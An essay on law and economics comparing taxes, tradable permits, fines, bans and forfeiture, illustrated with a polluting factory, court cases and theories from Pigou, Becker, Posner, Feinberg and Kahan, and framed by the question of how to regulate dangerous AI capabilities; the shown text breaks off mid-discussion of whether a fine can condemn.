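# Expressive and price-based sanctions for harmful activities, and the choice between them for dangerous AI capabilities

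## Prices, fines, bans and forfeiture

Governments discourage harmful activities mainly by charging for them while leaving them lawful, as with taxes on tobacco and fuel, or by forbidding them and punishing people who carry on. Economists have mostly argued for charges, since a firm that must pay for the harm it does will look for cheap ways to do less of it. Critics answer that a charge sells permission, and that the law ought to mark some conduct as wrong. The expressive content of a law or penalty is the judgement about the conduct that the public reads in it, apart from the burden it imposes.

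Governments that want to restrict dangerous AI capabilities now face the same choice. A dangerous AI capability is an AI system's ability to carry out, or seriously help with, grave harm such as a biological or cyber attack. Today's most advanced models, for example, can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write the code that exploits them. Officials and researchers have tried or proposed taxes, permits, fines, bans, paid export licences and model deletion, an order to destroy an AI model, usually because its developer built it from unlawfully obtained data. These instruments are easier to tell apart in an older, simpler setting.

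### Five ways to treat one factory

Take a factory that discharges waste into a river, where it kills fish and raises the cost of drinking water for a town downstream.

The government can set a price on waste by taxing each tonne, and the factory may then discharge as much as it is willing to pay for. If the tax rate equals the harm that one more tonne does to other people, economists call it a Pigouvian tax, after the English economist Arthur Pigou. The government can instead cap the total discharge of all the factories on the river, divide that total into permits of one tonne each, and let the holders trade them. Trading then determines the price. Taxes and tradable permits are both forms of priced permission, meaning any arrangement under which a harmful or risky act is lawful for whoever pays.

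A fine, unlike a price, is formally a penalty for breaking a rule. The government might limit a factory's discharge to 60 tonnes a month and fine it for exceeding that limit. A prohibition forbids the discharge however much the factory would pay, and the government can back it with criminal penalties, including prison for the managers. Forfeiture lets the state take the gains of an offence or the property used to commit it, which here could mean the money the factory saved by dumping its waste, or the plant itself.

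### The jump at the legal line

Robert Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) defines a price as money owed for doing something the law permits, and a sanction as a burden imposed for doing something the law forbids. Taxes and permits are prices, while fines, criminal penalties and forfeiture are sanctions. Cooter thought that legal philosophers treated all law as commands backed by threats and overlooked how badly officials run an economy by giving orders. He thought that economists treated all law as a set of prices and overlooked that some misbehaviour should not be permitted in exchange for payment.

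He also predicted that people respond differently to prices and sanctions. An unsigned summary of his article in the policy magazine *Regulation* (1985) explained why. Under a price, doing slightly more of the activity costs slightly more money, whereas under a sanction, even slightly crossing the line between permitted and forbidden conduct exposes the actor to the full penalty.

An invented example illustrates the effect of the jump. Suppose that the first tonne the factory discharges each month saves it about $100 in treatment costs, and that the saving falls by a dollar with each further tonne until it reaches zero at 100 tonnes. With no regulation, the factory discharges 100 tonnes a month. Under a tax of *t* dollars a tonne, it stops when one more tonne would save it only *t* dollars, which is at 100 − *t* tonnes. A tax of $40 a tonne cuts the discharge to 60 tonnes and a tax of $44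 cuts it to 56, so a small change in the rate causes a small change in the discharge.

The government could instead replace the tax with a limit of 60 tonnes and a fine of $5,000 for any month in which the factory exceeds it. Going from 60 tonnes to 100 would save the factory a total of $800 (with a limit of *L* tonnes, the saving from ignoring it is (100 − *L*)²/2). If the factory is sure to be caught, it stays at 60, and it would do the same if the fine were $4,000 or $10,000. But if the government moves the limit to 50, the factory moves to 50. This illustrates Cooter's prediction that behaviour responds strongly to where the line lies and weakly to the size of the sanction. At 60 tonnes, the factory pays $2,400 a month under the tax and nothing under the limit.

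The prediction depends on the typical sanction being more than enough to deter most people, so that few are near the point of indifference. If inspectors catch only one breach in ten, the expected fine falls to $500. A factory that cares only about money will then break the limit, and because a flat fine is the same for a large breach as for a small one, it will go all the way to 100 tonnes. The factory therefore hardly responds to changes in a flat fine while the expected fine stays above $800, but breaks the limit by as much as it can once the expected fine drops below that.

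Cooter's later working paper, *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis* (1999), compared prohibitions with what he called liability rights, a form of priced permission in which a court sets the sum. He traced the idea to Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), which applied a single framework to pollution and criminal sanctions. A liability right is meant to make the injurer bear the harm, so the right sum is whatever fully compensates the victim. Because a prohibition is meant to stop the act, its sum has to be measured against the injurer's gain. Taking away exactly that gain, which Cooter called perfect disgorgement, leaves the injurer as well off as if the injury had never happened, so a sum meant to deter must exceed that gain. For the factory, the price depends on the damage downstream and the sanction depends on its $800 gain,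 and the two amounts need not be equal.

From the same contrast Cooter derived a rule for choosing between prices and sanctions, according to which facts officials can learn more cheaply.

### The bad man's bill

None of this would matter to someone who cares only about the amount due. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later sat on the US Supreme Court, wrote that to learn what the law is, one should look at it as a "bad man" does, who cares only about the material consequences of his acts. To such a man, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make him suffer if he does certain things. Holmes asked what, from this man's point of view, "is the difference between being fined and taxed a certain sum".

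Holmes compared two ways of taking property. Statutes known as mill acts let a mill owner flood a neighbour's land in return for payment. A man who wrongfully takes another's property and cannot give it back also pays its fair value, as assessed by a jury. Since the sums are worked out in the same way, Holmes asked what was the point of calling one taking right and the other wrong. He could think of only two other consequences of the label. A contract to do a prohibited act is unlawful, and a wrongdoer who has paid all the damages cannot recover a share from his partners. He thought the law could drop both doctrines without much disturbance.

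Holmes denied that this was cynicism. He called the law "the witness and external deposit of our moral life", and asked his audience to set morals aside only to predict what courts would do. He also accepted, as an exception, that one could intelligibly speak of a duty where a court orders a defendant to stop and will jail him until he does. So even his bad man can tell a tax on discharge from an injunction against it, though he cannot tell the tax from a fine.

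The best-known reply came from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In its third chapter, *The Variety of Laws*, Hart described a criminal statute as setting up certain conduct as something to be avoided, whatever the wishes of the people it applies to. The punishment is meant to provide one motive for avoiding it, so the statute would still set an intelligible standard of behaviour without the punishment. If the factory's $5,000 fine were removed, the limit of 60 tonnes would remain as a rule that a manager could follow and a neighbour could appeal to, whereas removing the tax would leave no such rule. Hart therefore held that a fine, unlike a tax of the same amount, presupposes an offence, which is the breach of a rule meant to guide conduct.

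Holmes and Hart disagree less than they seem to. Holmes described how the law looks to someone indifferent to rules, while Hart described what someone who takes rules seriously can find in it. Whether Hart's distinction changes what happens in the river depends on how many managers take rules seriously, which we can't learn by analyzing the concept of law.

### Where courts have drawn the line

Holmes noticed that courts repeatedly had to decide whether a payment was a penalty or a tax. Two American cases show that the answer can matter a great deal, and that the payment's name is little help in deciding.

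In 1987 Montana began to tax the possession of illegal drugs. The rate for marijuana was the greater of $100 an ounce or 10 percent of market value. About two weeks later, police raided the farm of the Kurths, a family who had raised grain and livestock for years and had recently begun growing marijuana. The Kurths pleaded guilty, two of them went to prison, and the family forfeited equipment and about $18,000 in cash. The state then billed them almost $900,000 in tax. A bankruptcy court found most of the bill baseless under state law, which left a tax of $181,000 on 1,811 ounces of marijuana that the state valued at $46,000.

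In *Montana Dept. of Revenue v. Kurth Ranch* (1994), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this tax was a second punishment for the same offence, which the US Constitution forbids. The majority reasoned that a high rate and an obvious wish to deter were consistent with punishment but not enough to establish it, since cigarette taxes share both features and the Court had earlier upheld a federal marijuana tax at the same $100 an ounce. Montana's tax differed because people owed it only after the police had arrested them for the conduct being taxed. It also fell on "possession" of goods that the owner had never lawfully held and that the state had presumably already destroyed. A government that taxes cigarettes has decided to allow smoking but charge for it, and the majority saw no such decision behind a tax on something completely forbidden.

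The dissenters had a point, though. In her dissent, which the O'Connor Institute reproduces, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor began from the settled rule that a government may tax illegal activity, and the majority accepted that rule too. A tax on a crime is therefore not always a punishment, and the line between the two is less clear than Cooter's definitions suggest. According to the summary in *Regulation*, Cooter offered two practical ways to tell a price from a sanction. A price usually varies with the harm done and not with the actor's state of mind, while a sanction usually varies with the state of mind and need not track the harm. By those tests Montana's charge looks like a price, since it rose with every ounce and did not depend on intent. The Court reached the opposite result because it asked whether paying the tax could make the activity legal.

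That question also decided the second case. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required most Americans to have health insurance and charged those who went without it a sum that Congress called a "penalty". In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a statute barring lawsuits against a tax until the taxpayer has paid it did not apply, because Congress had not called the payment a tax. But the Court disregarded the label when deciding whether the payment fell within Congress's constitutional power to tax, and upheld it as a tax.

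In his opinion, reprinted by Insurance Journal (2012), Chief Justice John Roberts explained why the payment could be treated as a tax. No law attached any consequence to going uninsured beyond the payment itself, and the government agreed that a person who chose to pay had fully complied with the law. The tax blog Taxgirl described other features that supported this reading. The sum was not so high as to leave people no real choice, they owed it whether or not they had acted wilfully, and the ordinary tax authority collected it. The four dissenting justices answered, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Is ObamaCare's 'Shared Responsibility Payment' a Tax or a Penalty?*, that a penalty is a punishment for an unlawful act, and that the Court had never found a penalty so trivial as to be in effect a tax.

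Together, the decisions depend mostly on whether someone who pays has complied with the law. The amount also matters, because a large enough charge leaves people no choice. But the justices were deciding whether Congress could levy a payment and whether Montana could punish a family twice. They did not ask how the people who paid understood the payment, or whether the word "penalty" had made anyone more likely to buy insurance.

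### Why a fine is the ambiguous case

A tax on discharging pollutants is easy to distinguish from a prison term for doing so, but a fine is harder to classify. It is formally a sanction, because it follows the breach of a rule, but like a price it requires only money, and a person who pays it is often free to do the same thing again.

Some economists treat fines as prices. Steven Landsburg of the University of Rochester, as quoted in Liberty Unbound, argued that someone willing to pay $500 to drive at 25 miles an hour in a 20 zone ought to be speeding, because the benefit to the driver then exceeds the danger to others. The magazine replied that criminal penalties are not a price list and that nobody is welcome to commit an offence by paying for it. Landsburg's argument works only if the fine equals the harm, as a Pigouvian tax would. A legislature that set the fine to stop people from speeding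 had no reason to match it to the harm, so a driver's willingness to pay shows little about whether the trip was worth the risk.

Procedure can further blur the line between a fine and a price. On-the-spot fines in Britain let the recipient "discharge" liability for an offence, and officials tell people that paying is neither a conviction nor an admission of guilt. The law magazine The Justice Gap calls the result "semi-crime". Inflation can blur the line more slowly. Hart observed that when it shrinks a fine until offenders pay it cheerfully, they may come to feel it as a mere tax and lose the sense that the rule is meant seriously. In an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, parents at Israeli day-care centres seem to have treated a small fine for late pick-ups in much the same way.

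The factory that expects to pay $500 in fines and saves $800 by discharging has decided on financial grounds alone. It is breaking the law every month, but its accounts would look much the same if the government had sold it an unlimited right to discharge for $500. To make the fine work as a sanction again, the government could inspect more often. At $5,000 a breach, catching one breach in six would raise the expected fine above the $800 saving. The government could also increase the fine for repeated or deliberate breaches, or ask a court to order the factory to stop, in which case managers who defied the order would risk jail.

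## The economic case for charging for harm

Whether the factory discharges too much depends on how the harm each tonne does to the town compares with the money it saves the factory. Economists begin with this comparison, which neither Holmes nor Hart made. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou observed that investors consider their own returns but not the effects on everyone else. Smoke from city factories damaged buildings and vegetables, and residents had to pay for extra washing and artificial light. Factory owners ignored these costs because nobody could make them pay. Pigou wrote that the state could correct this by restraining such activities, most obviously with taxes. His examples included special taxes on alcohol and the British petrol duty, which helped to pay for the roads that cars wore out.

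Aslanbeigui and Oakes, in *On Pigou's Theory of Economic Policy Analysis*, argue that Pigou only analysed such taxes and never advocated them. Later economists were less cautious. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, challenged Pigou's treatment of factory smoke, which he said economists had largely followed. Coase is best known for the point that if bargaining cost nothing, a factory and its neighbours would agree on the same level of smoke whichever side the law favoured. But bargaining is costly when a factory's smoke affects thousands of residents, so the case for a tax is strongest where there are many victims.

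### Taxing each tonne

Suppose that each tonne the factory discharges does $40 of harm downstream. With the treatment costs assumed earlier, discharging each tonne up to the sixtieth saves the factory more than $40, and discharging each later tonne saves it less. The $40 tax therefore makes the factory stop at sixty tonnes. In general, if *q* tonnes bring the factory a benefit *B*(*q*) and do harm *H*(*q*), the best level is where one more tonne adds as much harm as benefit, or *B*′(*q*) = *H*′(*q*). A firm that pays *t* a tonne stops where *B*′(*q*) = *t*, so it chooses the best level if *t* is set equal to *H*′(*q*) at that level.

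Discharging 60 tonnes a month saves the factory $4,200 and does $2,400 of harm, for a net benefit of $1,800. With no regulation, the factory discharges 100 tonnes, saves $5,000 and does $4,000 of harm, so the net benefit is $1,000. Under a complete ban, the net benefit is zero.

A limit of 60 tonnes would lead to the same discharge as the tax, but an official would have to know the factory's treatment costs to choose that limit. If every tonne does the same harm, the official needs to know only that harm to set the tax. The factory's managers, who know the treatment costs, then decide how much to treat.

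The tax also rewards reductions below 60 tonnes. If an engineer finds a way to treat waste for $20 a tonne, a factory that pays the tax would save $20 on each of the remaining 60 tonnes by using it, while a factory that already meets the limit would have no financial reason to treat them.

Economists also object that a firm that obeys a limit pays nothing for the harm it still does, so its products are too cheap and customers buy too many of them. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, make this criticism of safety standards in general and add that it matters most for activities that do a lot of harm even when done carefully. A tax on the remaining discharge raises the factory's prices and gives the government revenue it can spend or use to cut other taxes.

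### Letting factories trade

Tradable permits fix the total discharge instead of its price. They are attractive because trading leads polluters to make the cheapest reductions without anyone in government knowing where those are. Martin Weitzman later worked out whether fixing the price or the quantity is safer when officials are unsure of the costs.

Suppose a second factory on the river also discharges 100 tonnes a month, but pays three times as much as the first to treat any given amount. The government wants to cut the total from 200 tonnes to 120. If it limits each factory to 60 tonnes, the first spends $800 on treatment and the second spends $2,400, for a total of $3,200.

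If the government instead gives each factory 60 permits and lets them trade, the second will buy 20 permits from the first, at about $60 each. The first factory now cuts 60 tonnes for $1,800, and the second cuts 20 tonnes for $600. The river receives the same 120 tonnes, but treatment costs $2,400 in total, a quarter less than before. Both factories gain. The second pays $1,200 for permits and saves $1,800 on treatment, while the first receives $1,200 and spends an extra $1,000 on treatment. They stop trading there because avoiding one more tonne would now cost either of them $60.

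The best-known test of the idea is the programme that the US Congress created in 1990 to cut emissions of sulphur dioxide, a gas from coal-fired power stations that causes acid rain. It began with the dirtiest plants in 1995, covered most of the others from 2000, and eventually capped emissions at 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what power plants had emitted in 1980. Plants received most of their permits free and had to hand one in for each ton they emitted. The programme backed the permit price with a sanction, under which a plant that ran short owed $2,000 for each excess ton, many times what a permit cost in the 1990s, and had to make up the shortfall later.

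In *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (2000), Carlson, Burtraw, Cropper and colleagues estimated that trading could eventually save $700 million to $800 million a year compared with achieving the same reduction through a uniform limit on emission rates. They found that plants had missed most of the possible savings in the first two years. Costs had fallen mainly because low-sulphur coal had become cheaper and technology had improved. The programme helped by leaving plants free to switch fuel, which a rule requiring particular equipment would not have done.

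A later study by Chan, Chupp, Cropper and colleagues, *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits of the Acid Rain Program* (2018), was less favourable. It put the saving in 2002 at about $200 million, but estimated that damage to health that year was $2.4 billion greater than if each plant had kept to its own allocation of permits. Eastern plants, which had more people living downwind, had bought permits from plants west of the Mississippi.

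The cut in total emissions brought far larger benefits to health, so this doesn't show that the programme was a mistake. But each permit allowed one ton of emissions wherever the plant stood, although a ton did more harm in some places than in others. A true Pigouvian charge would have been higher in the east. Some critics object to selling rights to pollute whatever the savings, but the way this market priced those rights was flawed even under the economists' own theory.

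### Dividing the harm by the chance of detection

Power plants in the programme had monitors in their chimneys that recorded emissions continuously, so they could hide very little of what they emitted. Most harmful acts are easier to hide, so a charge on them has to allow for the cases that officials never discover.

The American economist Gary Becker took up this problem in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968. He treated crime, like pollution, as an activity that harms other people, and assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do. If catching offenders cost nothing, the best fine would equal the harm done by one more offence. Some people objected that fines let offenders buy the right to commit a crime. Becker replied that a fine can be considered "the price of an offense", but so can any other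 punishment, such as six months in jail for stealing a car.

Becker preferred fines to prison because prison uses up guards, buildings and the prisoner's time. The United States spent about $1 billion on prisons and other corrections in 1965, not counting the prisoners' time. A fine only moves money from the offender to everyone else, and the government can use that money to compensate victims. Fines also require less knowledge, because the right fine depends only on the harm and the cost of enforcement, whereas officials choosing a prison term need to know how strongly offenders respond to longer sentences. Becker thought this difference might explain why economists who write about pollution hardly mention motive, while lawyers who write about crime always do.

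Polinsky and Shavell give the standard rule for offences that often escape detection. Let *h* be the harm an act does, *g* the gain to the firm, *p* the probability of detection and *f* the fine. A firm that cares only about average returns will act if *g* is greater than *pf*, its expected fine. If the gain counts as much as the harm, the act makes society better off when *g* is greater than *h*. The two conditions match when *pf* = *h*, so the best fine is *h*/*p*. Jeremy Bentham noted essentially the same formula in 1789.

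Suppose dumping a load of waste does $1 million of harm and inspectors detect one case in four. The fine should then be $4 million, so that the expected fine equals the $1 million of harm. A firm that would gain $1.5 million from dumping goes ahead, and a firm that would gain $0.6 million does not. An effective ban would stop both, losing the first firm's net benefit of $0.5 million.

For these two firms, any fine between $2.4 million and $6 million would have the same result. But the government doesn't know what each firm stands to gain, and $4 million is the only fine that leads to the right decision whatever the gain. If imposing the fine costs the state $200,000, Polinsky and Shavell would add that sum, making the fine $4.2 million.

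Landes's *Optimal Sanctions for Antitrust Violations* applied the same reasoning to cartels, groups of firms that agree to restrict output and raise prices. In his example, a cartel overcharges its customers by $100 and causes another $50 of harm by making some of them buy less. If the cartel also saves the firms $51 in production costs that they could not otherwise save, society is $1 better off, but if it saves them only $49, society is $1 worse off. If detection is certain, a fine of $150 lets the first cartel form and deters the second, while a fine of $10,000 deters both. Landes called an offence like the first an efficient violation and argued that penalties should deter only inefficient ones.

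Under this formula, the government can also save on inspectors by raising fines. If it raises the fine for dumping to $10 million, it can let the detection rate fall to one in ten and the expected fine will still be $1 million. At the extreme, fines would be enormous and hardly anyone would ever pay one.

Economists have found several reasons not to rely on huge fines with a very small chance of being caught. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, pointed out that if a thief will lose his hand for taking $5, he might as well take $5,000, so penalties have to rise with the harm. Courts also make mistakes, and a huge fine can deter people from lawful activities that look like offences. Offenders may also badly misjudge very small chances of being caught. The most serious problem is that many offenders could never pay such a large fine.

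### Firms that cannot pay

Suppose each of the two firms has assets of only $2 million. Whether the government sets the fine at $4 million or $40 million, it can't collect more than $2 million, so the expected fine falls to $0.5 million. The second firm, which gains $0.6 million, now goes ahead even though the dumping does $1 million of harm, and society loses $0.4 million.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and firms that cannot fully pay what they legally owe for the harm they cause. The judgment-proof problem is that money sanctions fail to deter them. If a firm has assets *A* and is caught with probability *p*, the most it can expect to lose is *pA*, so a fine can reflect the whole harm *h* only if *pA* is at least *h*. If a firm has $2 million in assets and its dumping causes $1 million of harm, inspectors would have to catch at least half of all dumping. The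 problem gets worse when a government saves money by inspecting less and fining more, because if inspectors catch only one case in ten, the same firm expects to lose at most $200,000.

The same shortfall affects how carefully people act. Shavell (2005) explained that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do take up risky activities too often and spend too little on care, because part of any large loss will fall on someone else.

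Owners can structure a business so that it holds few assets. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a taxi in New York sued Carlton, alleging that he had split his fleet among ten companies. Each company owned two cabs and carried only the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. New York's highest court held that the complaint did not give sufficient grounds for making Carlton pay personally.

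John Coffee's law article *No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick* (1981) called the corporate version of the problem the "deterrence trap". Coffee's example was a company worth $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime. If the chance of detection is below 10 percent, no fine can deter the company, because even losing everything would cost it less than $1 million on average. A court also can't imprison a company, as it can a person who can't pay a fine. Coffee added that a fine large enough to matter may fall on workers and shareholders who had no part in the crime.

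Prison for individuals is nevertheless the oldest of the economists' remedies. Becker accepted that where the harm exceeds what offenders own, governments have to add prison or some other punishment to the fine. Polinsky and Shavell would fine offenders as much as they can pay before imprisoning them. If a judge shortens a sentence and raises the fine enough to leave the offender equally badly off, deterrence stays the same and the state spends less on prison. Polinsky and Shavell would sometimes imprison employees even when the company can pay in full, because the company can at most dismiss them or cut their pay, which may not be enough to stop a manager from, say, rigging bids.

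Another remedy, which Shavell (2005) studied alongside a minimum-assets requirement, is to make firms buy liability insurance before they begin. An insurer that must cover the full harm will charge risky firms more, so even a firm with few assets faces the cost of its risks through the premium. This works only if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is. Otherwise the firm pays the same premium whatever it does, and has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. Insurance also doesn't help with deliberate wrongs, because people insured against the consequences of their own crimes would be freer to commit them, and insurers generally refuse to sell such cover. A minimum-assets rule avoids both problems, but it excludes small firms whose activities might be worthwhile.

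Governments can also act before any harm occurs. Polinsky and Shavell describe a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. The tank has a 10 percent chance of rupturing, which would cause $10 million of harm, so the expected harm from using it is $1 million. The government could charge the firm $10 million if the tank ruptures, or $1 million for using the tank, whether or not it ruptures. If the firm has $2 million, it can pay only the smaller charge in full. Under the larger one, it would expect to lose only $200,000, a fifth of the expected harm.

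Charging for the risky act requires inspectors to find the bad tanks. If they found only one in four, the fine would have to be $4 million, and the firm again couldn't pay it. Officials must also estimate the chance of a rupture in advance, whereas after a spill they can measure the damage. The $1 million charge is a guess where nobody can estimate that chance well.

### Where economists accept a ban

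Pigou did not think taxes could solve every problem. He wrote that builders who each pursued their own interest could not produce a well-planned town, and that an authority had to limit the height and spacing of buildings directly.

Becker's theory also leaves room for prohibition. If an act always does more harm than the offender gains, the best number of offences, leaving aside the cost of enforcement, is zero, and penalties should be high enough to reach it. If the harm nearly always exceeds the gain, a ban loses very little. Suppose that 99 firms would each gain $0.6 million by dumping a load of waste and one would gain $1.5 million, that each load does $1 million of harm, and that every firm has $2 million in assets. If dumping is detected one time in four, the expected fine is at most $0.5 million, so all 100 firms will dump, and the 99 will cause a total net loss of $39.6 million.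 A ban that worked would prevent that loss at the cost of the last firm's net gain of $0.5 million. It would need more than a fine, however, because these firms can't pay one large enough to deter them.

This analysis still counts the offender's gain as a benefit to society. Stigler doubted that it always should, and asked what evidence there was that society valued what a murderer, rapist or arsonist gained from the crime. Polinsky and Shavell do count gains, but they note that excluding them would have little effect on most of their conclusions, except that more acts would count as undesirable and the best penalties would be higher.

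If inspectors catch one case in four, the fine has to exceed $6 million to stop the firm that gains $1.5 million, compared with the $4 million that would make the firm pay for its harm. The fine then depends on the largest gain the government wants to outweigh. A government that relies on fines alone will therefore run into the judgment-proof problem sooner when it moves from pricing an act to forbidding it.

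In *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law* (1985), Richard Posner, a US appeals judge and a leading scholar of the economics of law, explained why some gains should not count. He argued that the main purpose of criminal law is to stop people from bypassing the market. Someone who wants his neighbour's car can offer to buy it. If he takes it instead and a court makes him pay its value, the court has to guess a value that negotiation would have revealed. The neighbour will also spend money on locks and the thief on ways around them, and neither expense produces anything.

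Posner's example was a jewel worth $1,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a thief. Charging the thief for the harm, as a Pigouvian tax would, costs him $1,000 and leaves him $9,000 ahead. Charging him $10,000, which Cooter calls perfect disgorgement, makes him indifferent between stealing and buying. Posner would charge about $11,000, so that the thief has to buy the jewel from its owner instead. If the jewel is worth more to him than to the owner, the two can agree on a sale, so forbidding the theft doesn't prevent a worthwhile transfer.

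This distinguishes a thief from a factory, whose discharge is a by-product of making something useful and whose managers can't negotiate with everyone downstream. A charge replaces a bargain that would be impractical to reach, whereas a thief usually avoids a bargain he could easily have made. Posner's exception follows the same logic. A starving hiker who breaks into an empty cabin and eats the food can't find the owner, so the law should excuse him or set the penalty low enough that he still eats.

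For violent crimes, almost no one could pay the right sum, because most people would not agree to die for any amount of money. Posner concluded that prison, the police and the punishment of failed attempts exist largely because offenders can't pay what deterrence would require. On this view, civil damages are enough to restrain most wealthy people, and criminal law is mainly for everyone else. He acknowledged that this might sound like a left-wing complaint, but defended the arrangement as efficient.

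The theory is harder to apply to crimes that are voluntary sales, such as selling narcotics. Posner found it hard to see why the law should forbid an exchange that both sides want unless it seriously harms others, and he left open which of these prohibitions could be justified on that ground.

Posner noticed that criminal fines tend to be much lower than damages for the same kind of wrong. He attributed this partly to the police, who raise the chance of punishment, and partly to the stigma of a conviction, which civil damages don't carry. He counted the stigma as an additional loss to the offender that, unlike a fine, isn't transferred to anyone else.

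## The case that some conduct must be condemned

Posner counted the stigma of a conviction as one more cost to the offender. Many philosophers and lawyers think instead that condemning the offender is a large part of the purpose of punishment. Their case contains three claims that writers on both sides often treat as one.

One argument for condemning some conduct, rather than only pricing it, is that sanctions carry meaning. If one factory pays $2,400 in tax and another pays $2,400 in fines, they lose the same sum, but the public may think worse of the one that broke the law. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg made the classic statement of this argument. The law professor Dan Kahan, in *What Do Alternative Sanctions Mean?* (1996), used it to explain why Americans resist fines as a substitute for prison.

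Another claim is that this difference in meaning changes behaviour. Managers may discharge less waste because a law has convinced them that discharging it is wrong, or because they expect their neighbours to be angrier if they do. The law professors Cass Sunstein and Richard McAdams have both defended versions of this claim.

The strongest claim is that the state owes condemnation to victims, or to its citizens, whether or not it changes what anyone does. Legal philosophers such as Antony Duff and Tatjana Hörnle defend this claim for crimes. Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes defend the broader view that everything the state does should express the right attitudes. Someone could accept that a fine disgraces a polluting factory in a way that a tax does not, but still doubt that the disgrace reduces river pollution or that the town is owed it.

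### Punishment and mere penalties

In *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965), Feinberg objected to defining punishment as hard treatment that an authority imposes on someone for breaking a rule. Parking tickets and offside penalties in football fit that definition, but Feinberg thought they weren't punishments in the way a prison sentence is, because they didn't express condemnation. *Punishment as Language* quotes his definition of punishment as a conventional way for the authorities, or the people they act for, to express resentment, indignation and disapproval. He thought the hard treatment itself could express this condemnation. When a court imprisons a man, "the very walls of his cell condemn him".

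Feinberg described several things a state can do by condemning someone. If a military pilot shoots down another country's aircraft over international waters, his government can disown the attack by punishing him. By contrast, when Texas law treated a husband's killing of his wife's lover as justified, the state seemed to accept such killings. Punishing an offender also shows that officials take a written rule seriously, and convicting the guilty person clears everyone else under suspicion. Compensation alone would do little of this, because a government can pay for damage without admitting that anyone did wrong.

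Pomona College's *The Expressive Theory*, a set of class notes on Feinberg's article, also describes legal uses of the distinction. It explains why people tolerate strict liability, which is liability without proof of fault, when the penalty is a fine but not when it is prison. Fining a careful dairy for contaminated milk costs the dairy money, whereas jailing its owner would condemn someone who had done nothing blameworthy. The distinction can also reveal when governments are punishing people under another name. Feinberg discussed a law that took away the pensions of people deported from the United States for past membership of the Communist Party. The Supreme Court had ruled that this was not punishment. In the Montana drug case, Feinberg would have asked whether the charge condemned the family, not whether paying it could make the activity legal.

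Feinberg's account is least convincing about fines, which he mostly classed as mere penalties. One of the Pomona students pointed out that cities fine drivers who park in spaces reserved for disabled people, and that many residents feel the resentment that Feinberg reserved for punishment. Another student thought that fines and prison differed only in degree. Feinberg admitted, in a remark Reeves quotes in *What Punishment Expresses*, that it is easier to show that punishment has symbolic significance than to say exactly what it expresses. Skillen, in *How to Say Things with Walls*, complained that the word "expression" covers several different things that philosophers ought to separate.

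The parking example suggests that how people see a fine depends on what they already think of the conduct as well as on the form of the penalty. If so, a legislature can't be sure that choosing a fine will condemn an act or that choosing a tax will excuse it.

### Why Americans resist fines

Becker argued half a century ago that fines are cheaper than prison, but American legislators have mostly ignored that argument for serious crimes. Kahan thought economists had overlooked that voters want a sentence to condemn the offender and tend to see a fine as a price. Even if a high price hurts the buyer, he wrote, "we do not condemn someone for buying what we are willing to sell". Imprisoning someone unmistakably condemns them because almost everyone values liberty. The problem with community service is that admirable people do it voluntarily, so imposing it as a punishment either flatters the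 offender or insults the volunteers.

Kahan concluded that prison and its alternatives are incommensurable, meaning that above a fairly low level of seriousness no amount of fines or community service can replace prison. This claim is about what the public will accept, so it depends on local convention. Coca-Vila's *What's Really Wrong with Fining Crimes* (2021) reports that fines make up roughly 80 percent of the criminal sanctions that German courts impose on individuals, including some for moderately serious crimes. Germans evidently don't see a fine as the price of permission to commit the offence.

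Mott and Solomon (2024), in *Alternative punishments*, tested whether Americans hold the view that Kahan attributed to them. They described four common types of federal crime to members of the public and asked for an appropriate sentence. Some participants could impose only prison, while others could combine it with supervised release, fines and community service. The participants with more options imposed significantly less prison, substituting supervised release for it almost one for one. If people thought that nothing could replace prison, the two groups should have chosen equally long prison terms.

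This counts against the strong form of Kahan's claim, though less than it appears to. Supervised release also restricts liberty, so participants may have replaced prison with it because they shared his view that taking away liberty is what expresses condemnation. The evidence on fines is more indirect. Participants imposed much larger fines than federal judges had imposed in similar cases, and raised them more consistently as the crimes became more serious. Mott and Solomon infer that judges are less willing than the public to treat fines as a substitute for prison. But judges also know that many defendants can't pay, and the federal sentencing guidelines give them a detailed method for calculating prison terms but only broad ranges for fines, such as $10,000 to $100,000 for some offences.

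In an experiment that Mott and Solomon describe, Leslie Sebba found in 1978 that participants thought a $250 fine was harsher than a month in prison. They didn't think a fine 200 times as large, $50,000, was harsher than a prison term 200 times as long, but one group ranked it about equal to ten years in prison. People could therefore equate fines with prison terms, though not at a constant rate. But severity isn't the same as condemnation, since a buyer can find a price painful without feeling ashamed to pay it.

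In 1996 Kahan recommended shaming penalties as an alternative to prison, such as publishing offenders' names or making drunk drivers display signs on their cars, because they were cheaper and condemned the offender at least as clearly. He withdrew this recommendation in *What's Really Wrong with Shaming Sanctions* (2006), arguing that shaming appeals to people who value tradition and close communities but offends people who value equality or individual freedom. He argued that prison lasts as a punishment because people with different outlooks can each find a meaning in it that they approve of, which he called expressive overdetermination.

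Kahan's retreat keeps the idea that sanctions have public meanings, but makes it harder to use. A sanction can condemn clearly and still fail politically because part of the public dislikes what choosing it implies about society. Legislators would need to know how each of several groups will understand a penalty, and Kahan's argument that shaming could never win wide support was itself a prediction about public opinion.

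### Whether a fine can condemn

The sociologist Peter Young gave a moral version of Kahan's objection. He thought it would be wrong to punish rape with a fine, because a fine suggests that money can make up for the harm and so puts a price on something that nobody should be able to buy. On Young's view, even a fine that took everything the rapist owned would treat the attack as having a monetary equivalent.

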